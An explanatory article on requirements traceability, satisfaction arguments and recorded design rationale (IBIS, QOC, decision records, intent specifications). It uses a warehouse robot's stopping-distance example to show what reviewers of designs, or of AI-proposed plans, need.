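# Requirements traceability and recorded design rationale: what makes a design or an AI-proposed plan reviewable

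## What does a reviewer need besides the design itself?

In a design review, people look for a design's faults before anyone relies on the finished product. Engineers review spacecraft, medical devices and aircraft software this way, usually at set points in a project, and the result helps someone decide whether the work may go on to its next stage. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, says in its *Design Control Guidance for Medical Device Manufacturers* (1997) that reviewers judge whether the design can meet its requirements and whether those requirements are adequate. Parnas and Weiss worked out a review method at the US Naval Research Laboratory while redeveloping the flight software of the Navy's A-7E aircraft. In *Active Design Reviews* (1985), they held that reviews exist to find errors and that a review has failed if the reviewers miss errors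 that are present.

Reviewers are usually at a disadvantage because they did not make the design. Its makers know what each part is for, which alternatives they rejected and what they assumed, while a reviewer gets drawings, code or a written plan. A human asked to approve a plan proposed by an AI system has the same problem.

Large projects have several reviews. NASA's *System Engineering Handbook* places a preliminary design review before detailed design and a critical design review before full-scale fabrication. Reviews start early to limit cost. The FDA describes an X-ray system whose designers had left exposure control to software. Late in development, a risk analysis showed several ways the system could overexpose a patient, and the manufacturer had to add an expensive independent back-up timer.

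### Who reviews

NASA uses peer reviewers, who are experts with no vested interest in the work, and standing review boards, which conduct independent reviews at the main stages of a project. It also requires a separate verification and validation effort for high-priority, high-risk software projects. The FDA's 1997 guidance explained a rule requiring each review to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review, because people too close to a design may overlook its errors. This reviewer could still come from the same company.

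A new device regulation replaced that rule on 2 February 2026. Lenz (2026) reported in *QMSR Town Hall Discusses Risk, Design, and Culture of Quality* that the FDA had confirmed that the international standard behind the new regulation does not explicitly require an independent reviewer. The agency still expects people who can give meaningful oversight. Strictly, an independent reviewer is a person, body or system that judges a design it did not make and does not answer to the maker. A colleague from the next office could satisfy the old FDA rule without meeting that definition.

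Independent reviewers are of little use without the right knowledge. The FDA's guidance describes a small manufacturer that showed a new device to several surgeons, who all thought it was terrific. Two operating-room nurses then joined the final review and disliked some of its features. Nobody had consulted a nurse until then, although nurses, rather than the surgeons who were the customers, were the main users. Parnas and Weiss wrote down the expertise they needed before they picked reviewers. For the part of the A-7E software that dealt with the aircraft's devices, they wanted device experts (who did not have to be programmers), programmers of similar devices, avionics programmers and people who knew the aircraft's requirements. They thought that knowing little about the particular devices might even help the avionics programmers, since their task was to look for gaps in the logic.

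### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a product meets its stated requirements, from validation, which checks whether it does what its users need where they will use it. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* bases verification on the approved list of "shall" statements and validation on a description of how people will operate the system. Tartal's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a set of FDA training slides on the new rule, summarizes verification as "I made the device correctly" and validation as "I made the correct device".

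The FDA's older guidance uses a building's fire alarms to illustrate the difference between verification and validation. Verifying the building means checking that there is a fire alarm within 50 metres of every location. Validating it means finding out whether people throughout the building can hear the alarm. If the building passes the first check but fails the second, the requirement is wrong.

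Tartal describes a similar case involving a portable device. The designers set its weight at 3 lb, give or take 1 lb, and the finished device passes at 3.2 lb. The review team then realises that lifeguards and the Coast Guard will use it at the ocean, along with everything else they carry. The designers had understood "portable" more narrowly than the users did, so the team adds a requirement that the device fit into a standard emergency bag.

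Validation can begin before there is a product. NASA's *Technical Requirements Definition* has reviewers check the requirements themselves, including whether each one follows from something a stakeholder wants and whether its writers used valid assumptions. A reviewer can do most of the verification with the requirements list and the product, but for validation the reviewer also has to know what the requirements were for.

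### A robot that must stop within half a metre

Suppose a warehouse robot must stop within 0.5 m of the point where it detects an obstacle. That is a requirement: a statement of what a system must do or a limit it must respect. The stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the rate at which the brakes slow the robot. The first term is the distance the robot covers before the brakes act, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. The designers take t = 0.1 s, and a = 3 m/s² on a dry floor. On a wet floor the wheels grip less and a falls to 2 m/s².

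| Speed | Floor | Before braking | While braking | Total | Within 0.5 m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | dry | 0.150 m | 0.375 m | 0.525 m | no |
| 1.4 m/s | dry | 0.140 m | 0.327 m | 0.467 m | yes |
| 1.4 m/s | wet | 0.140 m | 0.490 m | 0.630 m | no |
| 1.2 m/s | wet | 0.120 m | 0.360 m | 0.480 m | yes |

The designers choose 1.4 m/s, and the specification that reaches the reviewer contains only the line "maximum speed 1.4 m/s" about it. The line is correct for a dry floor, but on a wet floor the robot overshoots by 13 cm. The reviewer cannot tell this from the line, or see how thin the margin is. At 1.4 m/s the robot meets its requirement only while its braking deceleration a stays above about 2.72 m/s². Either losing a tenth of the braking or adding about 24 milliseconds of sensor delay would make it fail.

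Real robots behave much like this. The mobile-robot maker MiR warns customers in *Test braking distance* that doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance, and that a slippery floor, a heavier load or a downhill slope also lengthens it.

A reviewer looking at the 1.4 m/s line has three things to ask.

A reviewer needs to know what each part of a design is for. The speed limit serves the stopping requirement. It is a derived requirement, which means it comes from a design choice or an analysis and not directly from the customer. A trace link records this kind of connection between two items, such as a requirement and the part or test that answers it. Pinheiro, in *Requirements Traceability*, describes links that run backward from a requirement to its source, which may be a person, a law or an argument, and forward to the components that carry it out. Requirements traceability is the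 ability to follow such links in both directions, often using a table. The 0.5 m needs a source as well. A better scanner could relax it if it comes from the range of the robot's scanner, but not if it comes from a safety rule. Pinheiro cautions that a recorded link between a requirement and a test does not guarantee that the test really tests the requirement.

A reviewer also needs the design rationale, which is the recorded reasons for a design choice, with its assumptions and the alternatives the designers rejected. Here it would include the calculation that ruled out 1.5 m/s and some account of why the designers passed over 1.2 m/s, which would have been safe on both floors. The warehouse may have needed faster deliveries, or nobody may have thought of water. A reviewer would treat these two cases very differently, but the specification looks the same in both. Part of the rationale is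 a satisfaction argument, the reasoning that shows why a design meets a requirement, given its assumptions. For the robot, that is the second row of the table. NASA advises writing down the reason for a requirement along with the requirement, because the reason is often not obvious later and may be lost.

Finally, a reviewer needs to know when the choice stops being valid. An assumption is a condition, in the world or in another part, that the design relies on but does not guarantee. The robot's designers assumed a dry floor and a reaction time of 0.1 s. Neither assumption is a fault in itself, but a fault appears when the warehouse starts washing its floors during working hours and nobody knows that the speed limit depends on a dry floor.

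Parnas and Weiss noticed that reviews often reveal mistakes from earlier stages, including unstated requirements, obsolete requirements and design decisions written down as requirements. Their list fits the robot rather well. "Maximum speed 1.4 m/s" is a decision the designers could revisit, although it reads like something the customer asked for.

### What the reviewer receives

Another difficulty is that the people who chose the speed may not be responsible for the reaction time. One team builds the scanner and another builds the brakes, and the 0.1 s depends on how the two work together. An interface is the boundary where two parts meet and whatever passes across it. Parnas and Weiss gave a more demanding definition of the interface between two software modules, as the set of assumptions that the programmers of one make about the behaviour of the other. A list of signals and data formats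 is incomplete under that definition unless it also includes the timing and the conditions of use.

Parnas and Weiss give the example of a small program called INMODE, which reported whether the aircraft's system was currently in a given mode. Its description relied on the easily missed assumption that the system switches between modes instantaneously. If a switch was slow, a programmer who called INMODE partway through would get an answer whose meaning was unclear. The designers therefore listed the assumption in a separate section of the document. Reviewers could compare the list with the program's description, and a mismatch indicated an error in one or the other. Parnas and Weiss left out assumptions that apply to all designs.

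The submission is everything handed to a reviewer together with a design or plan. Reviewability is the degree to which a competent reviewer can find a design's faults from the submission, with the time and access available. Because reviewers have limited time, a larger submission can make a design less reviewable. In the conventional reviews that Parnas and Weiss wanted to replace, reviewers received a mass of detailed documents three or four weeks ahead, with the main structural decisions buried in it. Many of the reviewers had no training in software development, and most did not know all the goals and constraints of the design.

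Parnas and Weiss also changed what they asked reviewers to do. Their questionnaires asked which assumptions justified a function instead of whether some assumption did, since a tired reviewer can simply answer yes to a yes-or-no question. Reviewers can name the assumptions only if they read the document and the document states them.

### The claim and its rival

The claim to test is that reviewers miss faults they would otherwise catch when they have no record of a design choice's purpose, the reasons for it and the limits of its validity. After studying five accidents, Leveson concluded in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* that complex systems need specifications with requirements tracing and design rationale, and that experts in the field must be able to review them in depth. She called inadequate records of rationale "a very common problem". Her evidence comes from projects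 that went wrong, though, so it doesn't show how many successful projects had equally poor records.

The opposing view is that a good reviewer doesn't need the recorded rationale, partly because they can reconstruct it. An experienced engineer who knows the 0.5 m requirement, the 1.4 m/s limit and the reaction time can calculate in a few minutes that the design must brake at 2.72 m/s², and would then ask about wet floors. Reviewers also bring knowledge that no record contains. The nurses in the FDA's story did not need the designers' reasons to see that the device would be awkward to use, and hearing those reasons might well have changed their minds.

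Parnas and Weiss doubted that reconstruction works on a real project, because reviewers rarely have enough time and, even when they do, are unlikely to extract the information they need from the usual documents. Their long practice gives this judgement some weight, but they were describing their own method, and they gave no counts to support their report that it found many more errors than a conventional review would. The robot example also favours reconstruction, because it has only one formula and one requirement, and the engineer already knew which requirement the speed limit served.

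Testing can find faults without any recorded rationale, as the rival view also holds, but only if someone thinks to test the right conditions. MiR tells installers to test its robots' brakes under working conditions, with the heaviest and lightest loads, in every speed range and on the steepest slope, and to repeat the straight-line test five times at each speed. An installer who did this on a wet floor would discover the missing 13 cm without reading any rationale. MiR names friction among the things that lengthen braking, but its mandatory test conditions cover only load, speed and slope, leaving the state of the floor to the installer's knowledge of the site. A test also needs something to run, which makes it a late and sometimes expensive way to learn that a plan was wrong. Leveson's objection is narrower and concerns reused software. She holds that testing alone is not adequate and that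 engineers must analyse the software's safety afresh in the new system.

The two views lead to different predictions. If the rival view is right, reviewers should find about as many faults in the same time without the records as with them, and accident investigators should seldom find a fault that a reviewer would have caught had they known the reason for a requirement.

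## How does requirements traceability work, and what can be checked with it?

An engineer could remember the connection between the warehouse robot's one requirement and its one speed limit. Larger systems often have 1,000 to 10,000 requirements, so somebody has to write the connections down.

The usual definition of requirements traceability, from Gotel and Finkelstein's *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (1994), is "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement", both forwards and backwards. That life begins with whoever first wanted the requirement and continues through specification and design to the product in use, including any revisions. Pinheiro observes that under this definition people have to describe a requirement's life before they can follow it. A 1984 IEEE standard used a weaker definition, under which a specification was traceable if each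 requirement's origin was clear and later documents could easily refer to it.

### Back to the origin and forward to the product

Gotel and Finkelstein divided tracing into two kinds, split at the point where a requirement enters the requirements specification, the document that lists what the system must do. Post-specification tracing follows the requirement forward to the design, the code and the tests. Pre-specification tracing follows it back to the interviews, meetings, laws or older systems it came from. For the robot, tracing forward from the half-metre rule leads to the speed limit and the stopping test, while tracing back leads to the person who chose half a metre, who may remember that the figure came from the width of an aisle.

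Their studies involved over 100 practitioners. Most of the problems that people blamed on poor traceability came from inadequate tracing of requirements back to their origins. This is good evidence of where practitioners had trouble in the early 1990s, but it doesn't measure how many faults finished products had.

Finkelstein's *Tracing Back from Requirements* (1991) had already explained why tracing backward is harder. Projects tended to stop tracing at the customer's signature on the specification. After the signature, each document has a defined relation to the one before it, and the main difficulty is that programmers scatter a single statement, such as a time limit, across many parts of the code. Before the signature, the difficulty is that one sentence in the specification may combine what several people said, some of whom disagreed, and anyone tracing it back has to separate their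 contributions.

Finkelstein also considered the argument that formal methods make traceability unnecessary. If a program is derived from its specification through steps that provably preserve correctness, nobody needs trace links to show that the two correspond. But the proofs start from the specification, so they don't show where its contents came from.

*A Systematic Literature Review of Pre-Requirements Specification Traceability* (Mucha, Kaufmann and Riehle, 2024) covers 77 articles from three decades on tracing requirements back to their origins, and reports that most research has still gone into tracing them forward. *The Benefits of Pre-Requirements Specification Traceability* (Krause, Kaufmann and colleagues) combines 67 articles with interviews of ten practitioners at five companies. It lists 13 uses for links to origins, such as clarifying an ambiguous requirement, finding someone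 who can answer questions about it and recalling past decisions. Consultants were more aware of these uses than people working inside projects. The researchers suggest this is partly because consultants have to learn an unfamiliar project, often after something has gone wrong. Independent reviewers are in a similar position, since they also have to understand a project they didn't work on.

In the interviews, practitioners described what they expect from these links, which is weaker evidence than a measured benefit. The articles also contained little about the harm done by missing links. Krause and colleagues attached nearly 1,100 labels to passages in the articles, and only four marked a consequence of inadequate tracing back.

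### Earlier versions of the idea

In a working paper for NATO's 1968 software engineering conference, Randell praised three design projects (one of them his own, another by Parnas and Darringer) for making their systems "contain explicit traces of the design process". He meant that a system's structure should show how its designers had worked and how they thought its problems were related. This is at least as close to design rationale as to traceability, since he was not writing about links from requirements.

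By 1978 a large US Navy project on undersea acoustic sensors had a tool for building and maintaining a requirements database. In 1988 the US Department of Defense's *Defense System Software Development* generally required software contractors to trace requirements, although each contract could be tailored. Contractors had to document how requirements passed from the system specification down to the smallest separately testable units of software, and from those units back up to the software requirements.

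Under that standard's strict definition, a document was traceable to its predecessor only if it covered everything applicable in the predecessor, did not contradict it, and added nothing that had no basis in it. A separate criterion required at least one test of every requirement, with test cases for boundary situations as well as average ones. The standard that replaced it, the Department of Defense's *Software Development and Documentation* (1994), also had a clause on recording the rationale for key decisions.

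### The trace record as a graph

Engineers often keep trace links in a table called a traceability matrix. The same record is a graph in the mathematical sense, with requirements, sources, design elements and tests joined by links. Each link has a type, such as "derives from", "implements" or "tests". A program can check a record in this form for missing links without interpreting the content of the items.

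The following record for the warehouse robot is invented, and it contains one gap and one orphan.

| ID | Requirement | Source | Design element | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Stop within 0.5 m of the point where it detects an obstacle | Site safety rule | Brakes, scanner | Stopping test, dry floor |
| R2 | Drive no faster than 1.4 m/s (derived) | R1, by the stopping calculation | Speed governor | Timed run |
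| R3 | Start braking within 0.1 s of detection (derived) | R1, by the stopping calculation | Scanner, brake controller | |
| R4 | Carry loads of up to 100 kg | Customer order | Frame, brakes | Full-load run |
| R5 | Sound a warning before reversing | Request from warehouse staff | Buzzer | Reversing test |
| | | | Fast mode, 1.8 m/s | Timed run in fast mode |

The gap is in the row for R3, where nobody has planned a test of the reaction time. This test matters because the robot has only about 24 milliseconds to spare at 1.4 m/s.

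The orphan is fast mode, a design element that traces to no requirement. Perhaps a programmer carried it over from an earlier model. Fast mode has a test, which the robot may well pass by reaching 1.8 m/s. At that speed, the robot needs 0.72 m to stop on a dry floor.

Each completeness check searches for items that lack a certain type of link. If L is the set of links, a requirement r has no test when L contains no pair (r, t) for any test t. The same check with design elements in place of tests finds requirements that nobody has planned to meet, and the robot has none. Four of its five requirements have a test, so its test coverage is 80 per cent, though this figure counts the buzzer and the braking delay equally.

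Searching in the other direction finds design elements and tests that have no requirement. NASA's *SWE-052*, a handbook page on two-way tracing, advises teams to discuss each orphan and add the missing source if they decide to keep it. To keep fast mode, somebody would have to add a requirement for driving at 1.8 m/s to the same table as R1 and R2, where its contradiction with R2 would be hard to overlook. An earlier edition of the NASA rule, reproduced in *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, advised projects to check reused software for "orphaned or widowed requirements", meaning those with no parent or no child.

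Derived requirements also need to be checked for a recorded source or justification. R2 and R3 both trace back to R1 through the stopping calculation. If the source cell for R2 were empty, a reviewer would again see a speed limit with no reason for it. NASA calls for a justification for any requirement that has no higher-level parent, and a link to the design decision that produced the requirement can serve as that justification.

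These checks don't need expensive tools. NASA suggests that small projects use a spreadsheet, tracing safety-critical requirements in full and the rest less thoroughly. It also warns that a team may misclassify a critical requirement.

### Following a change

Suppose the site tightens its safety rule from 0.5 m to 0.4 m. Impact analysis means working out what else a change may affect. With a trace graph, the team starts at the changed item and follows the links outward. The links from R1 lead to R2, R3, the brakes, the scanner and the stopping test. Following the links one step further adds the speed governor, the brake controller and the timed run. The search doesn't reach R5 or its buzzer, so the team can leave them alone.

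The links show engineers what to re-examine, but the engineers still have to do the arithmetic. On a dry floor, either the speed limit has to drop to about 1.27 m/s or the brakes have to slow the robot at about 3.8 m/s² instead of 3 m/s².

The brakes also serve R4, the load requirement. Stronger brakes may be heavier, or may throw a load forward, so the team has to look at R4 too. Pinheiro describes a manager who does the same when deciding on a change request. The manager traces the affected requirements to the modules that implement them, then traces each module back to any other requirements it serves. The manager also looks up the programmers responsible and their schedules.

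If the manager kept following links in both directions, the search could soon cover most of a large project, because so many items share a part or a source. Pinheiro's manager stops when satisfied. The graph lists candidates, and someone who knows the system has to decide which matter.

While this work is going on, part of the record is out of date, so many tools mark links as suspect. When somebody edits R1, the tool marks the links between R1 and its neighbours. Each mark stays until a person has looked at the item on the other end and either changed it or confirmed that it still holds. If that person edits R2, the links from R2 become suspect too, so the marks spread only as far as people make changes. NASA recommends automatic alerts for items that depend on a changed requirement. These alerts work only if people check the linked item before clearing a mark, and nobody can tell from the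 record whether they did.

The search also has to start from something in the record. When the warehouse begins washing its floors during working hours, no row of the robot's table changes and no link becomes suspect, because the table has no entry for the assumption that the floors are dry. If the designers had recorded that assumption and linked it to R2, anyone checking the new cleaning schedule against the listed assumptions could have reached the speed limit in one step.

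### What the standards require

Under NASA's current software engineering requirements (2022), project managers must keep two-way traceability links, and which links they must keep depends on the class of software. Class A is software for crewed spaceflight, Class D includes basic research software, and Class F is general business computing.

| Links between | Classes A to C | Class D | Class F |
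|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-level requirements and software requirements | Yes | No | Yes |
| Software requirements and system hazards | Yes | Yes | No |
| Software requirements and design components | Yes | No | No |
| Design components and code | Yes | No | No |
| Software requirements and their verification | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software requirements and non-conformances (recorded failures to comply) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

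A reviewer of Class D software can therefore expect to see how the project verified each requirement, but perhaps not which part of the program implements it. The links to hazards show engineers which pieces of software are critical to safety. In the robot's case, a link from "robot hits a person" to R1 would lead to R2 and R3, and the missing reaction-time test would look much more urgent.

DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts it as a means of compliance when certifying an aircraft type, according to *What Is DO-178C?*, a guide from Jama Software, which sells requirements tools. The previous edition introduced two-way tracing, and DO-178C clarified what trace data developers should keep as evidence.

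Its demands also depend on how much harm a failure could do, and Level A is the most serious. At Levels A to D, developers link the system requirements allocated to software with the high-level software requirements. At Levels A to C, they also link high-level requirements to low-level ones, and low-level requirements to the source code, so a reviewer can pick a piece of code and ask which requirement it serves.

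By 1996, the FDA had issued guidance on tracing in medical device software. *The Role of Requirements Traceability in System Development* cites this guidance as an example of regulators responding to past safety data. Projects had often missed requirements or overlooked the effects of a change, and even small changes could cause significant safety and reliability problems.

A developer can keep all these links and still leave a reviewer unable to use them. NASA describes a case in which getting limited access to a project's records took about six months, and that access was still not enough for analysis with software tools. NASA concluded that contracts should distinguish permission to read records through a portal from delivery of the files. The checks on the robot's table take seconds on a spreadsheet file, but doing them for thousands of requirements through a read-only screen would be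 very laborious.

### What a link leaves open

If the robot's designers add the missing test for R3 and remove fast mode, the table will pass every completeness check, but the robot will still need 0.63 m to stop on a wet floor.

A trace link records that somebody considered two items related, but it does not establish that one satisfies the other. A computer can follow links to list the tests assigned to a requirement. As Pinheiro explains, somebody normally has to read and interpret those tests to find out whether they test the requirement. For example, the stopping test for R1 measures stopping distance only on a dry floor, and a reviewer would have to open the test description to find that out.

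The difficulty grows when several parts meet a requirement together. Pinheiro gives the example of a performance requirement, which may have no single responsible component. R1 likewise depends on the scanner, the brakes, the brake controller and the speed limit. It takes a satisfaction argument, such as the stopping calculation, to show whether their combined behaviour keeps the robot within 0.5 m, because links to all four would not show this.

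Some definitions of traceability blur this point. *Traceability and conformance in secure systems* (Randell and Sennett, 1991) describes it as the ability to link statements of requirement to the implementation objects "which satisfy them". (This is a different Randell from the one at the NATO conference.) Under that wording, someone must establish that an object satisfies a requirement before the link between them is correct. The Department of Defense's 1988 criteria also required a prior check, because nobody can tell whether two documents agree without reading both.

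On NASA's Orbital Space Plane project, the contractors produced traceability matrices that did not make clear why each requirement existed or which part of the system it was assigned to. The reviewers could not understand the contractors' work.

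## What belongs in a record of design reasons?

The robot's traceability table has no entry for the dry floor that its speed limit depends on. In the 1990s Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who were looking for a firmer basis for writing software specifications, worked out what has to be in place before anyone can conclude that a design meets its requirement. In one common notation their formula is

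W, S ⊢ R

where R is the requirement, S is the specification of the machine and W is a set of assumptions about the world it will work in. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from W and S together. Some writers use another letter for W. Santos, Breaux and colleagues (2024), in *Requirements Satisfiability with In-Context Learning*, write K for knowledge, and Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, write D for domain.

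R and S are easy to confuse. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, defined a requirement as a condition on the environment. A specification is a restricted kind of requirement, which a programmer can implement without knowing anything more about the environment. The robot's argument divides up like this:

| Part | For the robot |
|---|---|
| R | The robot stops within 0.5 m of the point where it detects an obstacle |
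| S | The controller keeps the speed at or below 1.4 m/s and applies full braking within 0.1 s of detection |
| W | The floor is dry; on a dry floor, full braking slows the robot at 3 m/s² or more; the stopping distance is v·t + v²/(2a) |

With all of W in place, R follows. Without the assumption that the floor is dry, R doesn't follow, even though the arithmetic and the speed governor are both still correct.

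Jackson's definition also explains how an assumption like this gets lost. A programmer can build the speed governor from S without thinking about floors, so a well-written specification leaves the floor out, and somebody has to write down W too. Zave says the framework makes it possible to determine exactly when requirements work is complete. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) defines that point as when engineers have found a W and an S that together satisfy R. By that test, a project that gives its reviewers only S leaves out part of the result.

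In these terms, a satisfaction argument is the reasoning from W and S to R. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* adds the condition that all the statements in the argument must be consistent with each other. Without this condition the argument would be worthless, since anything follows from a contradiction. For example, if one page of a document states that the floor is always dry and another states that it is wet at noon, a reader could derive from them that the robot stops within a millimetre.

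### Testing the assumptions

Van Lamsweerde's main example is an automatic handbrake that should release when the driver wants to start. The controller cannot detect what a driver wants, so the argument needs several steps. A driver who wants to start presses the accelerator, which raises the engine speed. A sensor reports the rise, the controller sends a release signal, and the brake releases. The specification covers only the controller's step, and the other steps are assumptions about the driver and the car.

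To test an assumption, van Lamsweerde negates it and looks for circumstances that would make the negation true. Engine speed can rise without anyone touching the accelerator, for example when the air conditioning starts, so the handbrake could release on a hot day when nobody wanted to move. The designers could make the controller allow for the air conditioning or give the driver a button.

A wrong design assumption may have caused an incident in which an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in the rain. The pilot was supposed to be able to engage reverse thrust when, and only when, the aircraft was moving on the runway. The software used pulses from the wheels to detect this movement, so the design assumed that the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway. On a wet runway, an aircraft can slide on a film of water while its wheels stay still. Godfrey and colleagues teach that the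 assumption was wrong in this case, the software blocked reverse thrust and the aircraft overran the runway. Van Lamsweerde says only that the assumption might have caused the incident.

The items in W need different kinds of checking. Van Lamsweerde calls a law of nature, such as the stopping formula, a domain property. A domain hypothesis is a description that may not always hold, such as the 3 m/s², which somebody can measure. An expectation is something people or other parts should do but the machine cannot make them do. The dry floor is an expectation about the cleaning staff, so somebody has to write a procedure and tell them about it. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) notes that Zave and Jackson put assumptions under domain knowledge, while van Lamsweerde treats them separately. Under either scheme, writing an assumption down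 lets engineers check it with whoever is responsible for that part of the world.

When the argument fails, Godfrey and colleagues offer three repairs:

- Strengthen S. The designers could lower the speed limit to 1.2 m/s, which is slow enough for a wet floor.
- Strengthen W. The site could agree to keep the robots parked until the floors have dried.
- Weaken R. The site could allow 0.65 m on wet floors, if its safety rule permits that.

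Strengthening W is the easiest repair to make on paper and also the easiest to abuse. In another example from the slides, a level crossing starts lowering its gate when a train is 200 m away. The gate takes 10 seconds, so the argument works if no train travels faster than 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. Adding that assumption completes the argument without slowing any trains. Two questions follow in the slides: whether the assumption is reasonable, and whether cars already on the crossing have time to get off it.

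A reviewer therefore has to judge whether W is true and whether R follows from it. Santos and colleagues describe a scheme by Haley and others that separates these tasks. A formal outer argument leads from the system's behaviour to the requirement, and an informal inner argument supports the claims used in the outer one. For the robot, the outer argument is the stopping calculation, and the inner argument would include the brake tests that support the 3 m/s² figure and what the site manager said about cleaning.

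People can disagree a good deal about informal arguments. Santos and colleagues had three investigators judge whether 18 short examples met the requirements for consent in European privacy law, after removing any wording that gave the verdict or the reasons for it. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.47. It rose to 1 after they discussed their differences. Nobody judged the examples with the reasons left in, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from removing them.

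### Recording why one option won

The stopping calculation doesn't show why the designers preferred 1.4 m/s to 1.2 m/s. Formats for design rationale deal with choices like this.

Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed the issue-based information system, or IBIS, in 1970. The textbook chapter *HCI in the software process* describes the method. A team writes down an issue, such as "How fast may the robot drive?", and attaches positions that would settle it, such as 1.4 m/s, with arguments for or against each position underneath. When an argument raises a new question, such as whether the floor is ever wet, the team records it as another issue with its own positions. Teams use IBIS during meetings, and it preserves the order of their discussion. Later versions turned the record into a browsable graph. One linked it to a kitchen design program that warned designers when they broke a rule and let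 them look up the reasoning behind the rule.

MacLean, Young and colleagues (1991), in *Questions, Options, and Criteria*, developed QOC, a notation that designers can fill in after a discussion. Designers write down a question, list the options and mark whether each criterion counts for or against each option. The question need not be one that anyone asked at the time, because QOC describes the available choices, not the discussion. Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, used QOC to organise the decisions that programmers make with AI coding agents.

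Suppose the warehouse's packing line needs robots that drive at 1.3 m/s or faster. The question is "What should the maximum speed be?", and the designers choose 1.4 m/s. A plus sign marks a favourable rating.

| Option | Stops within 0.5 m on a dry floor | Stops within 0.5 m on a wet floor | Keeps up with the packing line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | − (0.525 m) | − (0.713 m) | + |
| 1.4 m/s (chosen) | + (0.467 m) | − (0.630 m) | + |
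| 1.2 m/s | + (0.360 m) | + (0.480 m) | − |

A reviewer can recalculate any of the distances, but the column headings are probably more useful. If the designers had never thought of water, there would be no wet-floor column, and 1.4 m/s would win with two plus signs. A reviewer might well notice the missing column, because there would be only two headings to read. Options can also be missing. For example, nobody has considered a robot that drives at 1.4 m/s but slows to 1.2 m/s when it detects water.

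The ratings do not explain the choice, however, because 1.4 m/s and 1.2 m/s each have two plus signs and one minus. As *HCI in the software process* points out, QOC has no way to show that one criterion matters more than another. A reviewer would want to know why the designers put keeping the packing line busy ahead of stopping in time on a wet floor. Lee and Lai's Decision Representation Language has a richer vocabulary for relating options to goals and lets software track which decisions depend on which, but it is harder to use.

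Michael Nygard proposed a plainer format for software projects in 2011, the architecture decision record. Each record is a page or two long, covers one decision and has five headings. Here is one for the robot:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Decision 14: limit the speed to 1.4 m/s |
| Status | Accepted |
| Context | The robot must stop within 0.5 m. The packing line needs at least 1.3 m/s. The brakes give 3 m/s² on a dry floor and 2 m/s² on a wet one. The site washes its floors at night, when the robots are parked. |
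| Decision | We will limit the speed to 1.4 m/s. |
| Consequences | The robot stops in 0.467 m on a dry floor but needs 0.63 m on a wet one. The site must not run robots on wet floors. If it changes its cleaning hours, we must reopen this decision. |

This record gives the reason missing from the QOC table. The designers accepted the poor wet-floor result because they believed the robots would never encounter a wet floor. A reviewer can check that belief by calling the site manager, and can also ask who will tell the cleaners, since the last entry depends on them. When a team reverses a decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded, so nobody has to guess whether the 1.4 m/s limit still applies. Nygard's headings don't include one for rejected options, although some later templates do. The record above never mentions 1.2 m/s, so a reviewer would have to work out that the packing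 line ruled it out.

### Building reasons into the specification

IBIS, QOC and decision records are usually kept separate from the specification, but the intent specifications that Leveson described in 2000 include the reasons in the specification. The top level contains the system's purpose, its constraints and the assumptions about its environment. The levels below contain, in order, the principles the design relies on, the behaviour of each part as seen from outside, the internal design, and the code or hardware. Links connect each statement to the level above, where a reader can find out why it is there.

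A reviewer who found the number 1.4 in the robot's code could follow these links up to the governor's required behaviour, then to the stopping calculation, and then to the half-metre rule and the dry floor. Ordinary trace links could connect the same items, but an intent specification has a set place for the stopping calculation among the design principles, so a reviewer can see when it is missing.

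In its systems engineering handbook, NASA asks engineers to record why each requirement exists, what assumptions they made, how it relates to the way people will operate the product, and which constraints came from earlier design decisions. If a requirement dictates a method, they should explain why they limited the solution to that method. For the robot's speed limit, the entry on operations would naturally mention night-time cleaning. NASA also tells engineers to keep the rationale up to date.

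Reviewers can learn different things from each format, even when its authors have filled it in properly.

| A reviewer's question | Satisfaction argument | IBIS | QOC | Decision record | Intent specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the design meet the requirement? | Yes, if W is true | Only if someone argued it | A rating | Sometimes | Yes, if the assumptions are true |
| What has to stay true at the site? | Yes | Only if someone raised it | Only if it affects a criterion | Yes, under context | Yes, at the top level |
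| What else did the designers consider? | No | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Why did this option win? | No | From the arguments | From ratings without weights | Usually | Sometimes |
| Is the decision still in force? | No | No | No | Yes | No |

For a review of the robot, it would probably be best to combine a satisfaction argument with a decision record that has an added heading for rejected options. Together they would cover every row of the table in perhaps two pages. Larger projects have to be more selective. In *The value of design rationale information*, Falessi, Briand and colleagues (2013) ran two experiments with 75 master's students and found that the value of an item, such as an assumption or a related requirement, depended on the task. Keeping only the items that people had needed at least half the time cut the record roughly in half. Projects would therefore benefit from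 deciding what reviewers have to check before choosing what to record.

### A tidy account or the true history

Designers rarely work in the order these formats suggest. Parnas and Clements (1986), in *A Rational Design Process*, argued that nobody had ever derived a software system from its requirements without error or backtracking, and that probably nobody ever would. Customers don't know exactly what they want, and designers learn things during the work that force them to redo parts of it. Designers also bring favourite ideas from earlier projects, and may have to reuse old software to save money.

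They nevertheless wanted the documents to look as though the process had been rational. Designers should write what they would have written under an ideal process, in the same order. If a fact is missing, they note the gap where the fact belongs and carry on. If they find a mistake, they correct it in that document and all later ones. Maintainers who change the system should rewrite the documents as if the new design had been the original.

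Parnas and Clements compared this to mathematics, where a published proof is usually very different from the first one its author found, because readers care whether the theorem is true, not how somebody discovered it. They also thought that outsiders would find a standard process easier to review, and in an earlier version of the paper they offered the documents as a basis for preliminary design review. One of these documents contains a satisfaction argument, which shows that programs with the stated properties would meet their specification.

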